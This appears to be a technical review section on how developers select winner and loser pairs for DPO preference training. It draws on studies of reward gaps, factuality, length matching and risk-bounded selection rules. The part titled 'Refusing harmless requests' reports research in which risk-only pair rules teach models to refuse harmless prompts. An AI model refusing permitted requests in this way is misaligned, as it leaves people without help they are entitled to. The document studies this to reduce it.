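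A larger minimum gap between winner and loser doesn't always produce a better policy. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) tested minimum gaps from one to five points on a judge's scale. Raising the minimum cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, but the length-corrected win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0% and was highest at a minimum of three. The experiment didn't include a run without a minimum gap, and the stricter settings also changed how often a stronger teacher model supplied the winner. The results suggest that a developer can discard most pairs with little loss in win rate, but they give no strong reason to prefer one minimum over another.

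### Two strong answers make a poor pair

The studies so far mostly filter finished pairs. Melikidze and colleagues instead vary how the pair is chosen for each prompt, from a pool of 30 responses, each written by a different model. Besides the methods described earlier, they tested MaxMin, which pairs the best and worst responses after a judge has scored the whole pool, and the original UltraFeedback rule, which scores four random responses and pairs the best with one of the other three. DTS makes two random draws from the estimated rewards and takes the highest response in each, so it tends to select two strong answers. DeltaQwen always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version and treats the larger model's response as the winner.

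| Method | Responses judged per prompt | Average gain on four benchmarks | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| DRTS | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| DTS | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

DTS did worse than random selection even though it was good at finding strong winners. Melikidze and colleagues blame the small difference between the two responses, as they do for MaxMinLCB, because it makes the label noisier. Their judge rates each response from 1 to 5 on four qualities and the higher average wins, so when both responses are excellent, a one-point difference on one quality can decide the label.

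This looks inconsistent with Pan and colleagues' finding that making the loser stronger lowered AlpacaEval scores by less than three points. The size of the pools may explain the difference. Pan and colleagues ranked only five responses per prompt, whereas the best few answers from 30 models could be almost equally good, which would make the label nearly random. Xiao and colleagues' best runs took the loser from two standard deviations below the mean, and they also saw a large drop when they moved it close to the winner.

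DRTS and DeltaUCB avoid the problem by predicting the rewards first and asking the judge about only two responses that are likely to be far apart. This seems to have worked about as well as judging all 30. In the table, both methods score higher than MaxMin on the four benchmarks, by more than the 0.008 that Melikidze and colleagues consider significant, but their averages over five random seeds were lower than those scores and close to MaxMin's single result. With either method, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs were enough to beat 60,000 random ones. Both methods save labelling, but the developer still has to generate all 30 responses.

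DeltaQwen has the highest benchmark average and needs no judge. But its lead comes mainly from AlpacaEval, it did much worse when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with IPO or SimPO, and it produced by far the weakest reward model. They attribute this to a lack of variety, since every pair comes from the same two models. If all the pairs differ in the same way, a wide gap between winner and loser can't make up for it.

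### Near misses and gibberish

A loser can also be too close to the winner even when it is plainly wrong. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write code. Every winner passed its tests and every loser failed at least one, so a scorer that recorded only pass or fail would give every pair the same gap.

Cai and colleagues found that mistakes from smaller models made better losers than mistakes from the student, the model under training, for students of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The student's own mistakes are the usual choice because they seem the most relevant. For a 14-billion-parameter student, replacing losers from a model of its own size with losers from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model raised the share of correct solutions from 59.7% to 63.3%. Their explanation is that a strong student's mistakes are often near misses, which share most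 of their features with a correct solution and leave little for DPO to contrast. By contrast, *DCRM* recommends pairs with few edits between them, although it tested chat rather than code.

They also selected losers by their probability under the reference policy. With the same source model, less probable losers gave 63.1% and more probable ones 61.9%. But distance alone wasn't enough, since gibberish of the same length added little beyond further training on the winners. Code written for a different prompt worked better, and so did even code with its tokens shuffled. A useful loser apparently has to look like an attempt at the same kind of task.

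### When random pairs do as well

Oh and colleagues tested whether selection is worthwhile when the current policy supplies new candidates at every step. Their active rule first picks the prompts for which the policy's answers are most unpredictable. It then picks the pairs from those prompts that have the largest absolute implicit gap, and the judge labels them. They compared this rule with picking pairs at random. Both methods had the same number of labels, and each run lasted 625 steps.

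They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on data for harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, to the GPT-5 family. The table shows the harmlessness results for Gemma-2B as averages and standard deviations over three seeds. The win rate is against the model before DPO, and the accuracy change is the average over seven standard benchmarks, in percentage points.

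| Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 79 ± 32 | 97 ± 0 | −12.4 ± 14.1 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |
| Beaver (a safety model) | 55 ± 20 | 76 ± 20 | −9.6 ± 15.9 | 0.1 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork | 74 ± 3 | 73 ± 1 | 0.3 ± 0.6 | 0.2 ± 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69 ± 2 | 65 ± 3 | 0.3 ± 0.1 | 0.8 ± 0.1 |

With the two stronger judges, random pairs gave equal or slightly higher win rates. The largest difference was for Qwen3-1.7B with GPT-5-mini, where random pairs gave a win rate of 85% and actively selected pairs 66%. Active selection preserved slightly more benchmark accuracy with GPT-5-mini, but not with Skywork. Across all the harmlessness runs, each method had the higher win rate in six of the twelve combinations of model and judge.

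Active selection helped most where training was likely to collapse. The large standard deviations in the first two rows come from a few random-selection runs that failed badly. In one collapse with the Beaver judge, Gemma-2B's average response shrank from 206 characters to zero by step 500, while its measured win rate rose above 70%. A stronger judge also prevented these failures in the Gemma-2B runs. Active selection took about 20 times as long per step (181 seconds against 9).

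Random selection had two advantages here that it lacked in the experiments by Deng and by Melikidze. The judge labelled new pairs throughout training, so a filter had no fixed set of wrong labels to remove. All the candidates also came from one policy and probably differed less in quality than responses from 30 models, so a selection rule had less room to improve on random choice. Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, which never used an external reward gap. Their result is therefore a reason to doubt selection by implicit gap and unpredictability in online training, but it is weak evidence about best-versus-worst pairing from a pool that a reward model has already scored.

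## Selecting for the least risk

A developer who cares more about avoiding errors than about giving detailed answers can ignore how many claims are supported and count only the false ones. In the pool of six biographies, this risk-minimising rule makes D the winner, because it has no false claims, and A the loser, because it has eight. Best-versus-worst pairing selected the same two answers, but with A as the winner and D as the loser. Two developers with the same pool and the same perfect fact-checker would therefore train their policies in opposite directions if they used these different rules.

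### The pair (D, A)

The difference vector is (−10, −8), so the update lowers an answer's score by ten points for each true claim and eight for each false one. The last column starts from the same equal probabilities, with θ = (−0.3, −0.24).

| Answer | True claims | False claims | Score | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 0 | −20 | 64% |
| F | 3 | 4 | −62 | 18% |
| C | 7 | 2 | −86 | 9% |
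| B | 9 | 1 | −98 | 6% |
| E | 8 | 6 | −128 | 3% |
| A | 12 | 8 | −184 | under 1% |

The average number of false claims falls from 3.5 to 1.2, as the developer wanted, but the average number of true claims also falls, from 6.8 to 3.3. The share of claims that are true rises from 66% to 74%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would probably see an improvement. Yet F, which has more false claims than true ones, is now three times as likely as B, which has only one false claim. This happens because the policy learns to make fewer claims of either kind.

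This problem extends beyond the invented numbers, because saying little is the easiest way to avoid error. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true, an answer with one claim is free of errors 90% of the time, one with ten claims 35% of the time, and one with fifty claims only 0.5% of the time. The lowest-risk response in a pool will therefore often be one of the shortest, and the highest-risk response one of the longest.

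Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, had this problem when they scored summaries. Faithfulness, the share of a summary's statements that the source document supports, fell as summaries got longer, so a very short summary could score well but be of little use. They therefore compared models by the average of faithfulness and completeness.

### Comparing precision at equal length

Measuring risk as the share of false claims, rather than the number, helps somewhat. D still wins, but the loser is now F, with a factual precision of 43%. The difference vector becomes (−1, −4), which penalises false claims much more than true ones and puts B second. But the winner makes only two claims, so the policy still learns a slight preference for saying less.

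Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, add a limit on length. They sampled ten responses to each of about 4,000 fact-seeking prompts and scored them with VeriScore, a fact-checking tool that relies on search results. From all possible pairs for each prompt, they took the one with the largest gap in precision, provided that the gap was more than 0.1 and the winner's length was within 10% of the loser's. They dropped prompts with no such pair, which left 3,700 pairs. They limit length because more factual responses tend to be shorter, as they leave out false statements. Without the limit, the winner would usually be the shorter response, and DPO would train the policy to write much shorter answers.

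The log-linear model shows why this should work. If the winner and loser make the same number of claims, a winner with *k* more true claims must have *k* fewer false ones. The difference vector is then (*k*, −*k*), so a true claim adds exactly as much as a false one subtracts. B gets the highest score, and D falls below the average. (The pool of six has no pair that meets the limit if claims measure length. B and C come closest, but B is 11% longer.)

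Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering and tested it on six sets of factual questions. The table gives averages over the six sets. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a GPT-4o judge preferred the trained model to the original.

| Model | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0 | 23.5 | – |
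| After supervised fine-tuning | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| After fine-tuning and DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

The fine-tuning stage offers a rough comparison because it selected responses without limiting their length. Chen and colleagues also sampled ten responses per prompt for this stage and kept the one with the highest precision as the training example. After fine-tuning, the number of supported claims fell by a quarter. DPO on length-matched pairs then raised precision further and brought the number of supported claims above its original level. On biography questions, precision rose from 25.9% before training to 46.6% after DPO, and supported claims rose from 10.3 to 12.1.

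The fine-tuning stage also taught the model a new format, so selection may not explain the whole loss of detail. The published ablations vary the reward in reinforcement learning but not the pair rule, so they don't show how much the length limit contributed.

The low win rate after DPO suggests that precision and length don't cover everything a user wants. Irrelevant facts may be one cause, judging by the reinforcement-learning runs. When Chen and colleagues rewarded precision alone, the model reached 69.7% precision but won only 43.5% of comparisons, and some of its facts had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes said he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for giving a better answer than the original model raised the win rate to 54.4%, while precision fell by less than two points.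 A length limit stops the policy from avoiding errors by saying less, but the policy can still avoid them by filling the answer with correct facts that are off topic.

### Flipping the labels of existing pairs

Developers can also minimise risk in a dataset that already has winners and losers. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes F-DPO, in which GPT-4o-mini labels every response as factual or hallucinated. If the winner is hallucinated and the loser is factual, the two swap places. The original preference decides the winner only when both responses have the same label.

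The training set had 45,000 pairs, some built by having a language model insert errors into a correct answer. In 20,000 pairs, the winner was factual and the loser was hallucinated. In 15,000, both were factual, and in 10,000, neither was. F-DPO also changes the loss so that a factual winner needs a larger lead over a hallucinated loser before the loss becomes small.

The hallucination rate below is the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored under 5 out of 10 for factuality. The fourth column shows ordinary DPO on flipped pairs, which separates the effect of the labels from the effect of the new loss.

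| Model | Before training | DPO | DPO with flipped labels | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 26.0 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 17.6 | 8.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | – | 11.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | – | 30.0 |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models hallucinate more, which Chaduvula and colleagues attribute to preference data that favors fluent and confident answers. Flipping the labels lowered the hallucination rate by two to six points in the five models where they tested it separately. The headline result, Qwen3-8B's drop from 42.4% to 8.4%, comes mostly from the changed loss. Gemma-2-2B still hallucinated more after F-DPO than before any training. The gains were also smaller on AlpacaEval's prompts, where few answers had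 serious errors before training, and Qwen3-8B's rate there rose from 1.7% before training to 3.0% after.

There is only weak evidence that F-DPO teaches a policy to say less. Chaduvula and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B answer TruthfulQA's questions before and after training, and measured how much the wording overlapped with reference answers. BLEU-4 fell from 0.106 to 0.099 and ROUGE-L from 0.315 to 0.306, which they attribute to "more cautious, concise responses". Accuracy on the multiple-choice version rose from 50.0% to 58.5%. Helpfulness ratings on their own test set rose for all seven models, which suggests that the policies had not learned to give answers like D.

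The labelling instructions probably explain part of this. They required GPT-4o-mini to mark an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong, vague, incomplete or missing critical facts. A judge that followed them would fail D for leaving out most of the scientist's life and the other five biographies for their false claims, so all six would carry the same label and no pair would flip. A judge that looked only for false claims would pass only D, and F-DPO would then turn the pair (A, D) into (D, A). So the same selection rule can give opposite results depending on whether its risk score also penalises omissions.

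### Refusing harmless requests

A refusal makes no claims and contains nothing harmful, so it has almost no risk on any of the usual scales. A rule that looks only at risk will therefore prefer it to nearly every real answer. That is usually the right choice on a dangerous prompt, but the policy may start to refuse harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

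Correct labels don't prevent this, as *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) points out. If every refusal in the dataset is a winner, each label can be right and the policy still never meets a refusal that was a mistake. (DPO can also make refusals rarer, as Razin and colleagues found with pairs of similar refusals.)

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, measured both kinds of refusal in five language models, using 12,077 human-written Arabic prompts (10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful). They fine-tuned each model on a mixture of helpful answers and refusals, then ran DPO on 20,000 prompts. For the 10,000 harmful prompts, the winning response was a refusal and the losing one a harmful answer. For the 10,000 harmless prompts, the winning response was a helpful answer and the losing one a refusal. The table shows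 the percentage of prompts each model refused. It omits the fifth model, Fanar, because its DPO result wasn't measured directly.

| Model | Harmless: before | Harmless: fine-tuned | Harmless: DPO | Harmful: before | Harmful: fine-tuned | Harmful: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 19.4 | 16.5 | 16.3 | 86.2 | 92.3 | 88.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.6 | 22.0 | 31.3 | 79.6 | 92.8 | 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5 | 22.6 | 17.9 | 71.1 | 92.8 | 86.1 |
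| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 | 18.6 | 13.7 | 69.9 | 92.4 | 89.5 |

DPO made three of the models less likely to refuse prompts, whether harmful or harmless, but had the opposite effect on Llama. On this test set, Llama refused about 43 more harmful prompts and about 1,000 more harmless ones after DPO. The automatic judge that identified refusals agreed with human labels 88.7% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

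Zbib and colleagues also tried a version in which the pairs for harmless prompts compared two helpful answers, so a refusal was never the losing response. After one training run with these pairs, Llama refused 74.8% of harmless prompts, and it refused fewer harmful prompts (89.3%) than the fine-tuned model it started from. After another run with the same kind of pairs, it refused 29.5% of harmless prompts and 94.9% of harmful ones, close to the result in the table. Each result comes from a single run, and reshuffling during training may have removed the intended difference between the runs, which was the order of the data. The results show that this kind of training can go badly wrong, but not that pairs in which a refusal loses would have prevented it.

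Fine-tuning on refusals alone gave a clearer result. Three of the five models refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within ten training steps, and the two Qwen models did so within thirty. This test used no preference pairs, but it is the purest case of training on data in which refusing is always right.

Some developers now routinely build refusal pairs in both directions. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's report on an open model, describes pairing a safe winner with an unsafe loser for harmful prompts, and a helpful winner with a needless refusal for safe ones. The developers produce the needless refusals by instructing a model to refuse. The choice of harmless prompts seems to matter too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports fine-tuning experiments in which harmless examples containing the same cues as the harmful ones worked better than a general instruction dataset, even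 with far fewer examples. A cue might be a word like "inject" or "drop", which can signal danger but is routine in database programming.

A developer who tests only for successful attacks won't notice that a policy refuses too much. *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for choosing varied safety pairs, defines robustness as one minus the share of attacks that succeed, so a policy that refused every request would score perfectly.

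### Pairs that differ only in the decision

The best remedy in this literature removes the shortcut from the preference pair. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier, a model that splits an answer into claims, searches for evidence where it is unsure, and labels each claim as supported or unsupported. They worried most about false support, which lets an untrue claim pass as fact. Before training, Qwen3-8B made this error on 89% of the unsupported claims in one benchmark. A verifier that labelled every claim "unsupported" would never make this error, but it would be useless.

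Zheng and colleagues first trained the verifier on example runs of the whole procedure. They then had it check new answers and selected runs in which it had found enough evidence but still gave a wrong label. The original run became the loser. The winner was a copy with the wrong labels corrected and the claims, searches, evidence and notes unchanged. A modified DPO loss counted only the probabilities of the label tokens.

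They built 794 pairs this way. The correction changed "supported" to "unsupported" in 405 pairs and did the reverse in 389. A policy that always favoured "unsupported" would therefore rank 51% of the pairs correctly, which is about as good as guessing. In the log-linear model, the general push towards "unsupported" nearly cancels when the difference vectors are averaged, leaving the relation between the label and the evidence.

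The improvement was modest. For Qwen2.5-7B, which improved the most of three models, the false-support rate fell from 38.5% to 34.2%. Its macro-F1 score, which averages performance on the two labels and so drops if a verifier overuses one of them, rose slightly from 71.8 to 72.3. False support also fell in the other two models, and their macro-F1 held steady or rose a little. Zheng and colleagues don't report a run with corrections in only one direction, so the case for including both directions rests more on the argument above than on a measured difference.

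EAVer labels claims and doesn't write answers, and writing an answer rarely comes down to choosing between two words. *TrueBrief* is closer to that task because its model writes summaries. Lakara and colleagues made each loser by taking a correct summary, replacing names and other details with false ones, and rewriting some sentences, so that it kept roughly the winner's style. DPO on these pairs raised the faithfulness of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.73 after fine-tuning alone to 0.77, and completeness rose slightly. When the losers contained only the most heavily rewritten text along with the false details, faithfulness was 0.71. Perhaps the winners and losers then differed so much in style that the model learned style instead of accuracy.

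A developer could make similar pairs from the biographies by correcting all eight of A's false claims and using the original A as the loser. The difference vector would be (8, −8), the same balance that length matching gives, without having to find two answers of equal length in the pool. For the other direction, the developer could use D as the loser and a copy of D with more true claims as the winner. The corrected facts should already be somewhat familiar to the policy, because earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite suggests that training on unfamiliar facts can increase hallucination.

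### When risk alone is a sensible criterion

Whether D deserves to win depends on how much harm a false claim does. Suppose one false claim does *c* times as much harm as one true claim does good, so an answer is worth its number of true claims minus *c* times its number of false ones. A is the best biography if *c* is below about 0.43, and B is the best from there up to 7. D is the best only if one false claim does more harm than seven true ones do good. That seems far too strict for a biography, but it may be about right for a list of drug doses.

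Selecting on risk alone is also reasonable when the candidates hardly differ in support. If every response is a single label, or all of them cover the same points at the same length, the policy can't lower its risk much by leaving things out. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend F-DPO for factual, safety-critical and information-seeking tasks, and advise against it for open-ended or creative writing, where a true but plain answer may not be what the user wants.

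Developers can judge refusals in the same way. Zbib and colleagues suggest that a high refusal rate may suit a moderation system, while an assistant that handles sensitive but harmless questions should keep needless refusals low. Among the configurations they tested, moving from a 90% to a 95% refusal rate on harmful prompts raised the refusal rate on harmless ones by 7.8 to 23.4 percentage points, and one model had no configuration that reached 95%. For most assistants, a rule that rewards supported claims and caps unsupported ones is likely to work better than one based on risk alone. But a developer can still use risk alone for dangerous prompts, where no helpful answer is wanted, as long as the dataset also contains harmless prompts for which a refusal is the losing response.

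## Selecting for support within a limit on risk

A developer who wants detailed biographies with few errors can select for true claims among the answers that have few false ones. With *s* for support, *c* for risk and τ for the limit, the simplest risk-bounded rule is

$$\max_{w,\,l}\; s(w) - s(l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(w) \le \tau$$

With a limit of one false claim, this makes B the winner. B is a better winner than A, which won on support alone, or D, which won on risk alone. But the limit applies only to the winner, and the formula makes D the loser, which is a poor choice.

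### Four ways to combine support and risk

Developers can also compare the risks of the two responses, put risk strictly before support, or add the two scores with a weight. These rules pick different pairs from the same six answers:

| Rule | How it works | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the winner | The winner has at most one false claim | B | D |
| Condition on the pair | The winner has no more false claims than the loser | B | F |
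| Strict priority order | Fewer false claims wins, and true claims break ties | D | A |
| Weighted sum | Each false claim cancels one true claim | B | F |

The first two rules maximise the support gap. Because their condition applies to the pair, they must search for both answers jointly. The other two rules rank the answers and pair the top one with the bottom one.

Under a strict priority order, more support never makes up for higher risk, however small the difference. In this pool no two answers have the same number of false claims, so support never matters and the result is the same as selecting for the least risk. The order becomes more useful if the risk score records only whether an answer passes the limit. B and D then tie on risk, and B wins on support. The other four answers also tie, and F loses because it has the least support of them.

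In a weighted sum, enough true claims can always make up for false ones, which is why A won earlier when the penalty was small. A limit can also select answers that no weight would. Suppose the pool also had an answer with ten true claims and five false ones. It would win under a limit of five false claims. No weight would select it, because it beats B only if the penalty for a false claim is less than a quarter of the credit for a true one, and it beats A only if the penalty is more than two thirds of that credit.

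### The loser decides what the policy learns

Limiting the winner's risk does not limit the policy's risk. The table shows what the log-linear policy learns when B wins against each of three losers. The six answers start equally likely, and training continues until θ is 0.05 times the difference vector, as in the earlier (B, F) example.

| Loser | Reason to pick it | Difference vector | Most likely answer afterwards | Probability of B | Answers over the limit |
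|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Least support | (7, 1) | A (60%) | 15% | 84% |
| A | Most risk | (−3, −7) | D (57%) | 14% | 29% |
| F | Least support among answers over the limit | (6, −3) | B (34%) | 34% | 61% |

Before training, 67% of the policy's answers had more than one false claim. Training on B paired with D raises that to 84%. B has one more false claim than D, so the update slightly rewards false claims. It also strongly rewards true claims, and A has the most of those. The policy therefore learns to prefer A, which the rule had excluded for having too many errors.

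Pairing B with A has the opposite effect. B has fewer true claims than A, so the update penalises true claims as well as false ones, and the nearly empty D gains the most probability. B's own probability rises at first but ends below its initial 17%, even though B is the winning response. Only pairing B with F puts B first, and even then three in five answers break the limit.

Using both poor losers works better than using either alone. If the dataset contains (B, D) and (B, A) equally often, the average difference vector is (2, −3). B then scores 15, C scores 8 and A scores 0, so B has a clear lead and A becomes less likely. The policy learns from one loser to avoid saying too little and from the other to avoid making many errors.

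### Fewer errors without shorter summaries

In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) set conditions for both the winning and the losing response. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write the part of a hospital discharge summary that describes the patient's stay. They built 2,160 prompts from the records of 72 patients and sampled eight summaries for each prompt. A second, medical language model then compared every claim with the patient's records and labelled it as supported, contradicted or not addressed.

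Their score for a summary is a weighted sum:

$$U = n_{\text{sup}} - 3\,n_{\text{con}} - 0.5\,n_{\text{not}} + 0.25\min(n, 12) - 2\,n_{\text{rep}} - 2\,n_{\text{meta}}$$

The first three terms count the supported, contradicted and unaddressed claims. The fourth rewards the total number of claims, *n*, up to twelve, and the last two penalise repetition and stray text about the task. A summary with 14 supported claims, one contradicted and two unaddressed scores 13. If four of the supported claims were contradicted instead, it would score −3.

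The method keeps a pair only if it meets four conditions:

1. The winner scores at least 2 points more than the loser.
2. The two summaries differ by at most six claims.
3. The winner has at most two claims labelled as contradicted, and at most one high-confidence flag for contradiction.
4. The loser has at least one high-confidence flag.

The third condition limits the winner's risk. The fourth requires the loser to have some risk, so a summary can't lose just for saying little. These conditions left 1,513 pairs, with an average of 0.48 contradicted claims in the winner and 4.77 in the loser. Winners and losers had almost the same number of claims on average, so the pairs taught the policy roughly the same balance as length-matched pairs do.

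Liu and colleagues tested the trained policy on 120 prompts from 20 other patients. They also had GPT-4o judge the claims, because they had used their own checker in selecting the pairs.

| Method | Contradicted claims, own checker (%) | Contradicted claims, GPT-4o (%) | Supported claims per summary, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.7 | 11.6 | 12.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the winners | 10.1 | 10.0 | 12.8 |
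| Best of eight, chosen by the checker | 3.4 | 8.3 | 14.4 |
| DPO on the selected pairs | 1.9 | 6.4 | 14.6 |

DPO reduced errors without making the summaries less informative. The improvement was smaller when measured with GPT-4o than with the checker, which suggests that the policy partly learned the checker's own biases. In a blind comparison, two researchers preferred the trained policy's summaries to the original's for accuracy, by 56 to 18 in 100 assessments, and for preserving information, by 47 to 20. Fine-tuning on the same winners barely helped, so most of the improvement seems to have come from contrasting them with the losers.

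The gain was smaller on 1,000 patients from a related dataset. GPT-4o's estimate of contradicted claims fell only from 11.2% to 10.2%, although the number of claims per summary hardly changed.

To find out which conditions mattered, Liu and colleagues built other sets of pairs from the same 1,513 prompts and trained three models on each set.

| Pair rule | Contradicted, own checker (%) | Contradicted, GPT-4o (%) | Supported claims, GPT-4o | Repetition score |
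|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 1.3 | 7.4 | 13.1 | 0.018 |
| No risk conditions | 2.0 | 7.1 | 13.9 | 0.008 |
| No coverage or repetition controls | 1.6 | 8.6 | 12.4 | 0.090 |
| Random pairs | 10.3 | 10.2 | 11.6 | 0.084 |

Removing the coverage and repetition controls widened the error gap between winner and loser but produced a worse policy, as measured by GPT-4o. The winners now had about 1.6 fewer claims than the losers, and the policy learned to repeat itself.

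Removing the third and fourth conditions made little difference, and GPT-4o's evaluation showed no benefit from keeping them. This is weak evidence against limits in general, because 82% of the pairs stayed the same. The score already subtracts three points for each contradiction, so the top-scoring summary usually met the limit. A limit should matter more when the score doesn't account for risk.

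### Putting safety first

*SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses a strict priority order for prompts where a bad answer could cause serious harm. The model being trained scores its own responses for a primary quality, such as harmlessness, and for helpfulness. The response with the higher primary score wins, and helpfulness decides only when the primary scores are equal. The two responses must also differ by a minimum amount, counting both scores.

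The stated aim is to meet a safety threshold before improving helpfulness, but the pair rule has no threshold. It picks the safer response as the winner even when both are already safe enough. For example, a response that scores 9 for harmlessness and 2 for helpfulness beats one that scores 8 for harmlessness and 9 for helpfulness. The training loss also gives this pair extra weight, because it weights each pair by the absolute difference between the two responses' total scores.

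Another filter probably makes such pairs less common. The model reads all its sampled responses and their scores, then writes an improved one. The method keeps the prompt only if this new response scores higher than every sample on both qualities. When the new response wins a pair, it is therefore better than the loser on both qualities, and the priority order doesn't affect the result.

Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 300 prompts from the SafeRLHF dataset. According to a GPT-4o judge, the model's harmlessness on that dataset rose from 9.62 to 9.90 and its helpfulness from 5.23 to 7.14. On another test set, WildGuard, its harmlessness rose from 8.22 to 9.29, but its helpfulness fell from 6.11 to 5.26.

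The priority order may not have caused that fall. When Huang and colleagues used the standard DPO loss instead of their own, harmlessness on WildGuard rose to 9.57 and helpfulness rose slightly, to 6.25. They compared their method with merging separately trained models, but not with DPO on pairs ranked by a weighted sum. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the whole procedure than for the priority order.

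### Maximising the weaker score

*MINT* gives neither quality priority. Its min-selection rule ranks responses by the lower of their two scores and pairs the highest-ranked response with the lowest-ranked. A response that scores 0.6 on both qualities therefore ranks above one that scores 0.9 and 0.4, even though its total is lower. Ties go to the response with the higher total.

This rule comes from a family of averages. For scores *a* and *b* between zero and one, the generalised mean is

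$$M_p(a,b) = \left(\frac{a^p+b^p}{2}\right)^{1/p}$$

With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average, which lets a high score fully compensate for a low one. As *p* falls, the lower score counts for more, and as *p* approaches minus infinity, only the lower score counts.

The main test used conversations that offer emotional support. A language model scored each reply for practical progress and for warmth, and the method selected pairs from eight replies per turn. Both scores rose compared with the fine-tuned starting model. The weaker of the two went from an average of 0.37 to 0.64, and the gap between them fell from 0.26 to 0.16. In price negotiation, the weaker score rose from 0.58 to 0.66 compared with the untrained model. The same judge selected the pairs and graded the results. The comparisons also don't include DPO on pairs ranked by the ordinary average, so they show that training on balanced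 winners helps, but not that ranking by the minimum works better than ranking by the average.

Ranking by the minimum of the two scores does worse in the pool of biographies. Suppose the scores are factual precision and factual recall, with full recall at ten true claims. B wins because its lower score is 0.9, and D loses because its recall is only 0.2. Training on B over D teaches the policy to prefer A. Ranking by the average makes F the loser instead, so B gains the most.

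### Why a good selector can build poor training pairs

The most direct comparison of a limit with a weighted sum comes from engineering. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to design engine bodies for 3D printing. A good design must be feasible, meaning it is printable and fits the available space, and its mass must be close to a target. Infeasibility is the risk here, and closeness to the target mass is the support. A learned critic predicts both feasibility and mass. The feasibility score is a logit, which is zero when the predicted probability of feasibility is 50% and rises without limit as that probability approaches 100%. The mass score rises as the predicted mass gets closer to the target.

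The model generated 16 designs for each of 1,000 requirements. For each requirement, each selection rule ranked the designs and paired the top four with the bottom four, giving 4,000 pairs. The hard gate ranks designs by mass score but subtracts 100 points from any design whose predicted chance of being feasible is below 50%. The other rules rank designs by the sum of the mass score and a weighted feasibility logit. In the biography example, the hard gate with a limit of one false claim would pair B with F.

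Cieślak and Łubiński tested each trained policy by generating 16 designs for each of 1,000 new requirements. For every policy, the same selector then chose the design with the best predicted mass from those the critic classified as feasible. Answer@16 is the share of requirements for which an exact solver confirmed that the chosen design was feasible and on target. The contrasts below are average differences between winners and losers in the share of feasible designs and in closeness to the target mass.

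| Pair rule | Feasibility contrast | Mass contrast | Pairs shared with the gate | Answer@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 0.48 | 0.63 | 100% | 0.758 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.64 | 0.11 | 10% | 0.596 |
| Feasibility weight 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 15% | 0.770 |
| Feasibility weight 0.005 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 21% | 0.571 |
| Mass score only | 0.03 | 0.84 | 26% | 0.519 |

The gate beat the equal-weight sum by 16 points with the common selector, which also uses a feasibility threshold and so might favour the gate. Without a selector, 31% of the gate policy's individual designs succeeded, compared with 13% for the equal-weight policy.

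With equal weights, feasibility dominated the sum because its logits varied about ten times as much as the mass scores. The sum mostly separated feasible designs from infeasible ones, so the policy learned little about mass. Reducing the feasibility weight to 0.1 corrected this and matched the gate, although only 15% of the pairs were the same. A rule can therefore have a similar effect on the policy without selecting the same pairs as the gate. The average difference between winners and losers seems to be what matters here, and it also determines the first training step in the log-linear model.

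Cieślak and Łubiński had first chosen the weight by how well it selected a single design. Of the thirteen weights tested, 0.005 was the best. The design selected with it succeeded 23.8% of the time, compared with 13.4% for a weight of 0.1. But the pairs built with 0.005 produced a much worse policy. Selecting a single design depends only on which design ranks first, while building pairs also depends on which designs rank last.

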